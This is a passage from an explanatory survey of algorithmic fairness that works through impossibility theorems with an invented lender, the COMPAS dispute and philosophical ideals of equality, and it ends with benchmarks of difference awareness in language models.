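P(selected if the trait were *a* | *x*, *a*) = P(selected if the trait were *a′* | *x*, *a*)

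This measure also needs a causal model, because the trait may have affected other facts that would stay the same if the developer changed only the entry on the form. For a disabled applicant, the developer first uses the record to estimate background factors that disability did not affect. The developer then changes the trait in the model, recalculates whatever depends on it, such as an income that employers' discrimination reduced, and checks whether the lender's decision changes. The measure therefore protects people from a trait's indirect effects as well as its direct ones.

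Whether a decision counts as counterfactually fair depends on the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that somebody must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Researchers also dispute how much the measure adds. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it is nearly the same as requiring equal selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion.

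### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The lender's decisions have equal true positive rates and equal precision across groups, but very different false positive rates. Better programming would not remove this pattern, because a group's base rate, true positive rate and precision together determine its false positive rate.

Take a group of N people with base rate *p*. The number with the predicted trait is *p*N, so the model correctly selects TPR × *p*N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. Precision determines how many wrong selections accompany the correct ones: at 80% there is one wrong selection for every four correct ones, and in general the ratio is (1 − precision)/precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong selections. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)N people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate (FPR):

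FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

For group A this is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for group B it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086. Only the first factor differs, because group A has 600 reliable applicants and 400 unreliable ones, while group B has 300 and 700. Group A therefore has more correct approvals and, with them, more wrong ones, which are spread over fewer unreliable applicants.

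The lender could equalise the false positive rates by approving more unreliable applicants from group B. At a rate of 30%, it would approve 210 of the 700 unreliable applicants and the same 240 reliable ones. Its precision in group B would fall from 80% to 53% (240 of 450), making approval much weaker evidence that an applicant from that group is reliable. Alternatively, it could keep the precision at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 8.6%. By the same formula, group A's true positive rate would then fall to 23%, and the lender would approve only 137 of that group's 600 reliable applicants.

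Chouldechova drew the general conclusion that if the base rates of two groups differ, a model that satisfies predictive parity at a threshold cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at that threshold. (The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate.) The two usual exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. The formula allows a slightly wider exception than perfect prediction, because precision of 100% makes the false positive rate zero in both groups whatever the true positive rate. A lender that approved half of the reliable applicants in each group and nobody else would meet this wider exception, although few lenders could do so.

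The conflict is among three equalities. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold, as they do in the lender's figures, so someone who cares only about those two does not have to give up either one in this case.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool sold by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared the scores given to people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with what happened over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk because, according to the company's guide, medium and high scores attracted more interest from supervision agencies. These are the results for the two largest groups, with base rates and selection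 rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new offence within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (higher risk) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the tool's errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a higher-risk score, and White defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures largely support this claim, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with higher-risk scores went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized the investigation, found that the COMPAS scores were calibrated.

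Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal error rates of some kind. Critics had complained that ProPublica's threshold was too low, but she found a large imbalance even when she counted only scores above 7.

The theorem does not justify the particular imbalance that COMPAS had. With ProPublica's counts, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. If the tool had been equally precise for both groups and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants, rather than the actual 1.9 times. The tool flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of White ones, which widened the gap, while its slightly higher precision for Black defendants narrowed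 it. The base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but a different tool or threshold could have distributed it differently.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in assembling its data, which inflated the share of people who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes precision substantially but hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Both sides also counted new arrests as reoffending, so the gap in base rates may partly reflect policing.

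### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no decision. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group. The average score among people who have the predicted trait must be the same in each group, and so must the average among people who lack it.

The lender's numbers are enough to follow the proof. Calibration fixes the total of all the scores in a group: if 100 people score 0.8, their scores add up to 80, and 80 of them repay. Across a whole group, the scores must therefore add up to the number of people who would repay, which is 600 in group A and 300 in group B. Let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *x* the average score of people who would default. If both averages are the same in the two groups, then:

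600*y* + 400*x* = 600 (group A)

300*y* + 700*x* = 300 (group B)

The first equation gives *y* = 1 − 0.67*x* and the second gives *y* = 1 − 2.33*x*. Both hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so everyone who would default must score 0 and everyone who would repay must score 1.

The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions only if the available facts allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, a developer can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score is useless for choosing between applicants. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of human experts estimating probabilities would face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

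### Demographic parity and the other measures

Perfect prediction is an exception to both theorems, but it still violates demographic parity when the groups repay at different rates. A lender who could foresee every repayment would approve 600 people from group A and 300 from group B. The lender would make no errors and would satisfy equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration, but would approve group A at twice the rate of group B.

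When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for any model that is better than a lottery. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is its base rate. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Suppose the lender has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% in both groups. With base rates of 60% in group A and 30% in group B, it approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a difference of 15 points (30 points × 0.5). The difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means that reliable and unreliable applicants have the same chance of a loan.

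Calibration and demographic parity conflict when groups have different base rates. The average calibrated score in a group equals its base rate, so if the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, the scores cannot have the same distribution in both, as demographic parity requires.

Matsui Smola and Smola bring these results together by sorting the group measures into three families. Independence generalises demographic parity to the whole range of scores, separation does the same for equalised odds, and sufficiency requires a score to mean the same in every group, as calibration does. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, only a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency.

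The summary that "any two conflict" is true of these full versions but can mislead about the weaker ones that organisations usually report. Two of the weaker measures are sometimes easy to satisfy together if a third is ignored. For example, the lender could keep a random half of its approved applicants in group A and reject the rest. It would then approve 300 people in each group, and 240 of each 300 would repay, so it would satisfy demographic parity and have equal precision. But it would also refuse 360 reliable people in group A and only 60 in group B, so its true positive rates would be 40% and 80%.

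Their main theorem generalises this warning. If the data for two groups differ in any way, a model that passes a finite list of group tests will fail some further test, even if the base rates are equal. The result depends on a demanding idea of fairness that counts any remaining difference between the groups' data as a violation, though some of those differences may be harmless. The theorem still shows that a completed checklist cannot prove a model fair. Its framework does not cover individual or counterfactual fairness.

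These measures can also conflict with the rule of leaving out the protected trait. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and gave them calibrated scores. At every threshold applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but the organisation then has to use the trait in its decisions.

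### How close a model can come

The theorems rule out exact equality on certain combinations of measures, but they do not imply that every gain on one measure worsens another. Suppose better information lets the lender halve both kinds of error in both groups. In group A it would correctly approve 540 people and wrongly approve 60, and in group B it would correctly approve 270 and wrongly approve 30. The true positive rate and the precision would each stay equal across the groups and rise to 90%, and the gap between the groups' false positive rates would shrink from 21 percentage points to 11.

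Organisations also rarely need exact equality. In a second theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that scores can approximately meet their three conditions only if prediction is approximately perfect or base rates are approximately equal. The usefulness of this result depends on what "approximately" means in practice.

Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and precision that would keep two groups within a given tolerance of each other on all three measures. As the tolerance rose from zero to ten percentage points, the number of combinations grew from 3,640 to 199,314. They then examined five real datasets, covering exam results in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loan defaults in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census data. In each, they looked for a set of people that an organisation could select while keeping the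 three measures close between groups and losing no precision. Only three of the 32 combinations of prediction task and protected trait had no such set at any number of selections. With a tolerance of five points, they found solutions where the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20.

Whether a solution existed depended on more than the size of the gap between base rates. For American commuting times, the base rates of different racial groups differed by as much as 20.6 points, but all were fairly close to 50%, and solutions existed when the organisation selected between 5% and 55% of people. For a German-language exam in Ukraine, the rural and urban base rates were 27% and 8.6%, a smaller gap of 18.4 points, but no solution existed.

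This work is less encouraging than it looks, for two reasons. First, the search used the real outcomes, so it showed that a suitable set of people existed, but not that a model could find them from what an organisation knows beforehand, which Bell and colleagues leave as an open problem. Second, a fixed tolerance is easier to meet when the rates are low. Suppose the invented lender has money for only a fifth as many loans and draws lots among the people it would have approved. Its false positive rates fall from 30% and 8.6% to 6% and 1.7%, which are within five points of each other, but group A's rate is still 3.5 times group B's. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people often makes the measures easier to reconcile, perhaps partly because small rates can differ by only a few points.

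Research in 2025 and 2026 has largely moved from whether the measures conflict to how much conflict remains. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues, citing Bell and colleagues, that inconsistent measures need not prevent anyone from building responsible systems. Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact lower limit for one combination. The gap between two groups' selection rates, plus the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), must be at least the gap in their base rates multiplied by either group's (TPR − FPR). The lender with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% in both groups meets this limit exactly, with a 15-point gap in selection rates and no gap in error rates. In tests on three datasets, most existing methods for removing group information from data fell well short of the best combination available, so their users were giving up more than the theorem required.

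Benger and Ligett start from calibrated scores and calculate the most accurate decisions that satisfy their strict version of predictive parity. They can also find the decisions that come closest to equalised odds while still satisfying it, and these are often nearly as accurate. Their method may need to use the protected trait and make some decisions at random, which not every organisation could do or defend.

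These methods work only if developers report more than one measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a study with a single measure can hide the trade-off its readers need to see. It also cites a result by Sariola and colleagues that casts doubt on editing the data as a way around the theorems. After they resampled hiring records to give the groups equal base rates, the usual measures suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

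Measurement error limits precision in any case. If a group has only 50 people who would repay, and the model approves 80% of such people in the long run, the rate in a single sample could easily range from about 70% to 90%, so a five-point gap between groups would be weak evidence of a real difference. Ferrara finds that standard checks often raise false alarms about small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, and miss real disparities in larger ones. Bell and colleagues add that dividing people by several traits at once usually increases the differences in base rates, which leaves fewer solutions.

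### When base rates change

A model can also pass a fairness test when it is introduced and fail it later, even if nobody alters the model. For example, a local factory might close, reducing the number of applicants in group B who would repay from 300 to 200. If the lender's model still approves 80% of reliable applicants and 8.6% of unreliable ones, its precision in group B falls from 80% to 70%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when base rates shift, a model better than chance will generally lose demographic parity and predictive parity, except by coincidence. Equalised odds still holds as long as the error rates stay the same.

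The decisions may change the base rates. Both original theorems treat the number of people who would repay or reoffend as fixed, but people may behave differently if they know how an organisation will judge them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who weigh the burden of complying with a rule against what they stand to gain from a favourable classification. In this model, an organisation can equalise the groups' base rates through its own choices, and so achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. If complying is systematically more burdensome for one group, however, this works only when that group has more at stake in the classification than the other, so the organisation achieves equal rates by giving people unequal incentives.

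## The ideals of equality behind the measures

When base rates differ between groups, a developer has to give up at least one measure of fairness, and the theorems don't show which one. The reasons for choosing come from ideals of equality, which philosophers were debating long before computers scored loan applicants. But one ideal can support different measures in different settings, and people with opposed ideals sometimes favour the same measure.

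### Why theories of discrimination fit algorithms poorly

An obvious starting point is to ask what makes discrimination wrong. Binns examines two well-known answers and finds that neither transfers easily to algorithms.

One answer is that an unfair decision is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will. On this view, only the people behind a model can be at fault, such as a developer who deliberately builds in a bias or an official who carelessly ignores a disparity. There are no grounds to object to a carefully built model that burdens one group for reasons nobody intended or could have foreseen.

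The other answer is that discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. Suppose smokers are less productive on average and an employer rejects an applicant for smoking. The applicant is judged by how productive other smokers are. But this theory would make every predictive model discriminatory, since a model gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded facts. It would also make skills tests discriminatory. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer points out that an employer who sets such a test is generalising from test scores to performance at work, and some people who fail would have done the job well. If all selection relies on generalisation, the sensible complaint is that a particular generalisation is too crude, or that it places a burden on people who should not have to bear it.

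Binns concludes that these theories may miss what is wrong with algorithmic decisions. Egalitarianism offers a better basis for identifying the problem. It holds that people are in some basic sense equals and that some inequalities need correcting, though egalitarians disagree about which ones.

### Formal equality and treatment by merit

In hiring and admissions, formal equality usually means that the best-qualified applicant gets the place. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, consider this moral progress over societies where family rank decided who got what. The rule gives applicants a standard they can work towards, and patients, pupils and customers someone who can do the job.

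The simplest measure that matches formal equality is to leave protected traits out of the model. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that formal equality also requires a test to be equally valid for every group. Their example is the SAT, an American university admissions test. It overstates the promise of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates the promise of those who can't, so a university can ignore everyone's background and still fail to select on merit. Checking calibration within groups would reveal the fault, because students in one group would do better at university than students in another with the same score.

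The main objection concerns what happens before and after the contest. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. After a contest, winners tend to keep winning and losers to keep losing. A bank that sees a poor credit record may lend only at a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default and have a worse score next time. If an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios and promotes them more slowly, the men really will be better qualified when a senior post comes up. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering." US law forbids employers to discriminate in training, but lets them prefer the better-trained candidate.

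A defender of merit can accept all of this and reply that the final contest is the wrong place to repair it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes, instead of scrapping the charge or complicating it with exemptions. This is a good reply only if somebody makes the compensating change, because otherwise the people who lost out early in life will keep losing out.

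### Hedden's coins

Hedden also gives a well-known argument that fairness requires at most one of the usual statistical measures, calibration within groups. In his example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

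| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Selection rate (algorithm predicts heads) | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each person and predicts as well as anyone could, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal, because room A contains clearer cases while everyone in room B is close to 50–50. None of the ten can therefore be a necessary condition of fairness. Only calibration could still be one, and Hedden also finds it compelling in its own right.

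One objection is that fairness concerns decisions, and predicting a coin toss is not a decision. Hedden answers that attaching prizes and penalties to the predictions would not make the algorithm unfair to people in either room.

A more serious reply is that a room is not like a race or a sex. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, affects people's circumstances and behaviour, but argues that a single fair case is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi respond that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a credit score describes how other people with similar records behaved and is only as informative as the bank's records.

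Suppose the invented lender knew nothing about applicants in group B except their group, and gave them all a score of 0.3. The scores would be calibrated, because 30% of the group would repay, but with a threshold of 0.75 the lender would refuse all 300 reliable applicants. If it kept good records on group A, people in group B would have a reasonable complaint that a calibration test would not reveal. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, but the further conditions he suggests concern the algorithm's inner workings, such as whether it uses a protected trait. The coin example shows that error rates can differ without unfairness, but not that a lender may ignore the difference when it results from how much the lender chose to find out about each group.

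Other philosophers doubt even that fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when employers hire without algorithms, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Everyone also belongs to several groups, and scores calibrated for women and for Black applicants may not be calibrated for Black women. Only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every group a person belongs to.

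Calibration can also conflict with the rule against using the protected trait. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that the coins in room A landed heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. Calibrated scores would then have to use the room. Hedden is inclined to use it rather than give up calibration.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes Spanning, a condition weaker than calibration. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. If Spanning captures what people value in calibration, one of the best-known conflicts between fairness measures disappears.

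### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The philosopher Robert Long argued in 2021 against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt the measure is that a group's false positive rate depends partly on people who were never close to the threshold. Suppose 300 more people from group B apply to the lender, none of whom could repay, and the lender refuses them all. The group's false positive rate falls from 8.6% (60 of 700) to 6% (60 of 1,000), although the lender has not changed any of its decisions. Equalising the rates can also mean applying different thresholds to people who are equally likely to repay.

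Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a different use of error rates, comparing the balance between the two kinds of error across groups. A court's threshold reflects how it weighs detaining someone who would have caused no trouble against releasing someone who commits a crime. If its errors lean much more toward needless detention for one group than for another, it may be giving that group's freedom less weight. In ProPublica's figures, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two it wrongly cleared, compared with about three White defendants for every four.

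Even this measure has two versions. The invented lender passes the version that counts people, because it makes as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals in each group (120 of each in group A and 60 of each in group B). It fails Hedden's version, which divides the rate of wrong approvals by the rate of wrong refusals, because the result is 1.5 in group A (30% to 20%) and 0.43 in group B (8.6% to 20%).

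Hellman and Long disagree less than it first appears. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself, and Hedden also allows that unequal rates can be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people in each group are clear cases. An overseer who finds a large gap therefore has good reason to examine the label, the inputs and the threshold, but not yet to equalize the rates. Hellman adds that making algorithms more accurate overall would reduce the unfairness.

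### Fair equality of opportunity

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, responded to the problem of unequal preparation by arguing that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, however rich or poor their parents are. Arif Khan and colleagues summarise this as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". The principle applies mainly to schools and other places where people develop their abilities, and by the time a model scores an adult, it is too late to supply the missing education.

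Computer scientists have therefore adapted the principle to the moment of selection, so that a selector should judge talent and motivation and disregard differences in qualifications that come from unequal chances. If every group has the same spread of talent and motivation, each should succeed at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Researchers have also linked equalised odds to Rawls. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) favours demographic parity for access to education and jobs, or a conditional version that compares selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Despite its name, the measure called "equal opportunity" fits the principle poorly, because it protects people who already have the predicted trait and does nothing for those who never had the chance to develop it.

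The best argument for the ideal is that nobody chooses their parents. The strongest objection to using it in selection is that parity reproduces the result of equal chances without providing those chances. If an engineering course admitted students whose schools never taught the necessary mathematics, many would fail unless the course also taught it. Parity between ethnic groups can also leave Rawls's concern with class unaddressed, since a university could achieve it by admitting the richest applicants from every group.

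### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is just if it results from people's free choices and informed risks, and unjust if it results from luck. Some count natural talent as luck too. Luck egalitarianism fits the common belief that people should not suffer for what they could not help.

Binns applies luck egalitarianism to COMPAS, which used facts such as crime among a defendant's family, but not race. Critics objected partly because these facts correlate with race. A luck egalitarian would object even without that correlation, because nobody chooses their family.

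The economist John Roemer turned the idea into a procedure. It sorts people into types by the circumstances they did not choose, then compares each person's effort with that of others of the same type. If one pupil studies harder than 90% of pupils from poor families, and another studies harder than 90% of pupils from rich families, Roemer treats their efforts as equal, even if one studied for more hours, and concludes that they should do equally well. If a university counts group membership as the only relevant circumstance and ranks applicants within each group, it will admit the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

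Heidari and colleagues brought economists' models of equality of opportunity into machine learning in 2019. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes how they divide the facts about a person into "circumstance" and "effort". Under this approach, having parents who could pay for a tutor would not justify a better result. Arif Khan and colleagues support the focus on equality of opportunity, but object that mathematical proofs can hide moral views that developers should be able to state and defend.

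In practice, it is hard to tell choice from luck. A pupil may study less because of a job or a sick parent rather than a lack of effort, and the data seldom record such things. Anderson raises a deeper objection, that a strict luck egalitarian would owe nothing to someone who gives up paid work to care for a relative, because that person has chosen to be poorer. Binns adds the example of a person who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it. A model that counts the address against them penalises a choice that deserves protection.

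### Individual and group fairness

Beliefs about choice and luck also explain much of the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness. Suppose an employer adjusts a model to invite more women to interview, and it then rejects a man whose qualifications are very similar to those of women it invites. The man can appeal to individual fairness and the employer to demographic parity. Binns argues that these measures do not rest on rival principles. The two sides disagree about why women's records look weaker, and each could express its view through either kind of measure.

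| Belief about the gap between groups | Matching individual measure | Matching group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices caused it | Compare recorded facts as they stand | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust social structures caused it | Adjust the facts for disadvantage, then compare | Demographic parity |

A university that treats a score of 65 from one group as equivalent to 75 from another is making this kind of adjustment. Binns imagines a bank whose clerks were more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. A man and a woman who paid equally late could have different records, so comparing the raw records would be unfair to the woman as an individual.

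An individually fair model gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded facts. Some lawyers and philosophers instead want an official to assess each case on its own facts, including those not in the records. Binns suggests that people who want case-by-case judgement should reconsider whether to use a model at all.

Binns shows that the conflict is between ideals of equality, not between two kinds of mathematics. A man who was refused an interview may still believe that the original records were accurate, and no choice of measure will settle whether they were. Most gaps between groups also have several causes, so someone has to estimate how much each contributed. An adjustment of ten points for a whole group will be too large for its privileged members and too small for its poorest.

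### Priority for the worst off

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls ranked it below fair equality of opportunity, so Buijsman uses it for decisions that do not control access to education or jobs. Under this principle, an organisation should find out which kind of error most affects people's welfare and choose its fairness measure to match. It should accept a less accurate model only if the worst off gain overall.

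Buijsman's main example is a study of mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. Correcting a model for racial bias raised the number of Black applicants it approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820. Total lending to Black applicants rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall false positive rate rose by 362%, and Buijsman infers that many of the new borrowers could have ended up in debt. If so, the correction may have harmed the people it favoured, even though it looks good when judged by approval rates. The inference assumes that the model predicted repayment. If it predicted whether past lenders would have approved an application, a false positive is an application they would have rejected, not necessarily a loan that the borrower could not repay.

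In medical diagnosis, Buijsman expects a missed illness to do more harm than a false alarm, at least if doctors confirm the result before treating anyone, and therefore recommends equal false negative rates. But the difference principle concerns how well the worst off do in absolute terms, so it supports missing as few of their illnesses as possible, even if their rate differs from that of other groups. One attraction of the principle is that it gives no reason to make anyone worse off just to close a gap.

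In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

The strongest reply is that organisations rarely know how a decision will affect people years later. Buijsman accepts this, but thinks a rough estimate of these effects is better than an exact measure of the wrong thing. It is also unclear whose welfare a single organisation should put first. Buijsman thinks the principle puts the poorest people in society ahead of the sickest patients, which is awkward for a hospital, although treating the sickest first may help the poor too.

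The same ideal of equality need not apply to every decision. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that social life has separate "spheres of justice", each with its own rules. Binns gives the example of tests, which seem fair for choosing employees but not for deciding who may vote, because voting rights should not depend on talent or effort. At airports, social solidarity may be a reason to search every group at the same rate, even if base rates differ.

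### Substantive equality and group subordination

People who understand substantive equality as the end of group subordination look first at the relations between groups. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon rejects "treat likes alike" as the basic rule and instead asks whether an inequality is part of a social hierarchy, in which one group ranks above another and has more resources and respect. The best argument for this ideal is that it explains why some disparities matter more than others. A model that rejects more left-handed applicants may be flawed, but one that rejects more Black applicants also adds to a long history of exclusion.

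Demographic parity is the usual measure that comes closest to this ideal, but Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that no mathematical measure is enough. Green calls the dominant approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines one decision in isolation. A pretrial tool that predicted perfectly who would reoffend would satisfy both calibration and equalised odds. But Green argues that past and present discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that produce more crime. A court that followed the perfect tool would therefore detain a larger share of Black defendants, punishing them for conditions that others had imposed.

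Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", addresses what happens before and after the decision. A "relational" reform reduces the gap between groups beforehand, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing. A "structural" reform reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them. For example, several US jurisdictions stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green cites evidence that reoffending did not increase there. Courts could also help high-risk defendants. Mayson, a legal scholar, wants courts to respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible, and thinks risk assessment could be valuable in such a system.

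For university admissions, relational reform means giving Black and White children equally good schools. Structural reform means creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that admission matters less.

Green chooses a reform first, and only then asks whether an algorithm could help with it. Several American states, for instance, use algorithms to clear criminal records faster. If a disparity does not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision would not worsen one, Green accepts the ordinary fairness measures.

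The theorems still hold after these reforms, but base rates move closer together or mistakes do less damage. The obvious reply to Green is that such changes take years, while a judge has to decide about a defendant today and has no power over schools or housing. Support programmes also have limited places, so a court that must choose whom to help will face the same conflicts between measures, although a mistake will then deprive someone of a place rather than of their freedom.

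### The objection to measuring against an ideal world

Fazelpour and Lipton, who object to starting from an imagined just world, share much of Green's dissatisfaction. They argue that the usual measures miss some injustices because those measures only compare groups. A judge who refuses parole to everyone treats all groups equally but still wrongs prisoners who deserved release.

The usual measures also do not reflect how a disparity arose. Black students are under-represented in American higher education compared with White students, while East Asian students are over-represented. Both patterns violate demographic parity. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the first stems from well-documented discrimination, whereas East Asian students do well despite discrimination against them. A university would misunderstand at least one of these gaps if it treated them as the same problem.

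Corrections that ignore causes can also go wrong. Lipton and other researchers studied a method that trains a model to admit men and women at equal rates but forbids it to use gender. Using data on applications to a computer science graduate programme, they found that the model favoured applicants whose characteristics were more typical of women. It favoured those in fields that more women had chosen, such as human–computer interaction, and disadvantaged those in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning, including the women who applied in them.

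Fazelpour and Lipton also read the impossibility theorems differently from most people. They take the theorems to show that one decision-maker cannot remove every disparity alone, not that fairness is impossible. A lender, for example, controls its own predictions but not the history that produced its applicants' circumstances, so this limit is unsurprising in an unjust society.

A company can cite a measure as proof that its product is fair. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, relied on demographic parity alone when it described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

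Fazelpour and Lipton would use ideals as hypotheses about how to solve a particular problem, and revise them if they fail. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but people must first agree that there is a problem. A believer in merit may see nothing wrong with an accurate test that favours people who were taught well, which a luck egalitarian would consider unjust. More knowledge of causes will narrow that disagreement only when it is about facts.

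### Difference awareness in language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, apply formal equality even where this causes errors. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, define "difference awareness" as a model's ability to treat groups differently when the context warrants it. Of the 37 existing sets of fairness tests they reviewed, 32 were based on treating groups identically.

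They then built eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them the same. Each question lets the respondent choose one group, the other, or a third answer that treats them equally. Four sets are factual. One of their questions asks whether a shop that forbids headwear may turn away an interviewee for wearing a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion. The other four sets depend on values. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, White Americans or neither group into a given occupation.

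The difference-awareness score is the share of correct answers on the questions that call for a distinction. A second score, contextual awareness, is lower if a model draws distinctions where it should not. Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

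The researchers also added instructions to be unbiased, using four wordings from earlier work. These instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case on the three larger models they tried. A model could correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation, then answer that they were not when told to be fair. Instructions to notice differences improved difference awareness but worsened contextual awareness.

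The factual and value-based results should be interpreted separately. Formal equality is a rule about how to treat people, and following it doesn't require denying employment statistics, so errors on the factual questions are failures under any ideal. The value-based questions, however, assume an answer to part of the dispute. For example, a person who opposes all affirmative action would answer "neither" to every recruitment question and score zero for difference awareness. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of the values and advise users to choose the question sets that suit their purpose. They also warn that multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use.

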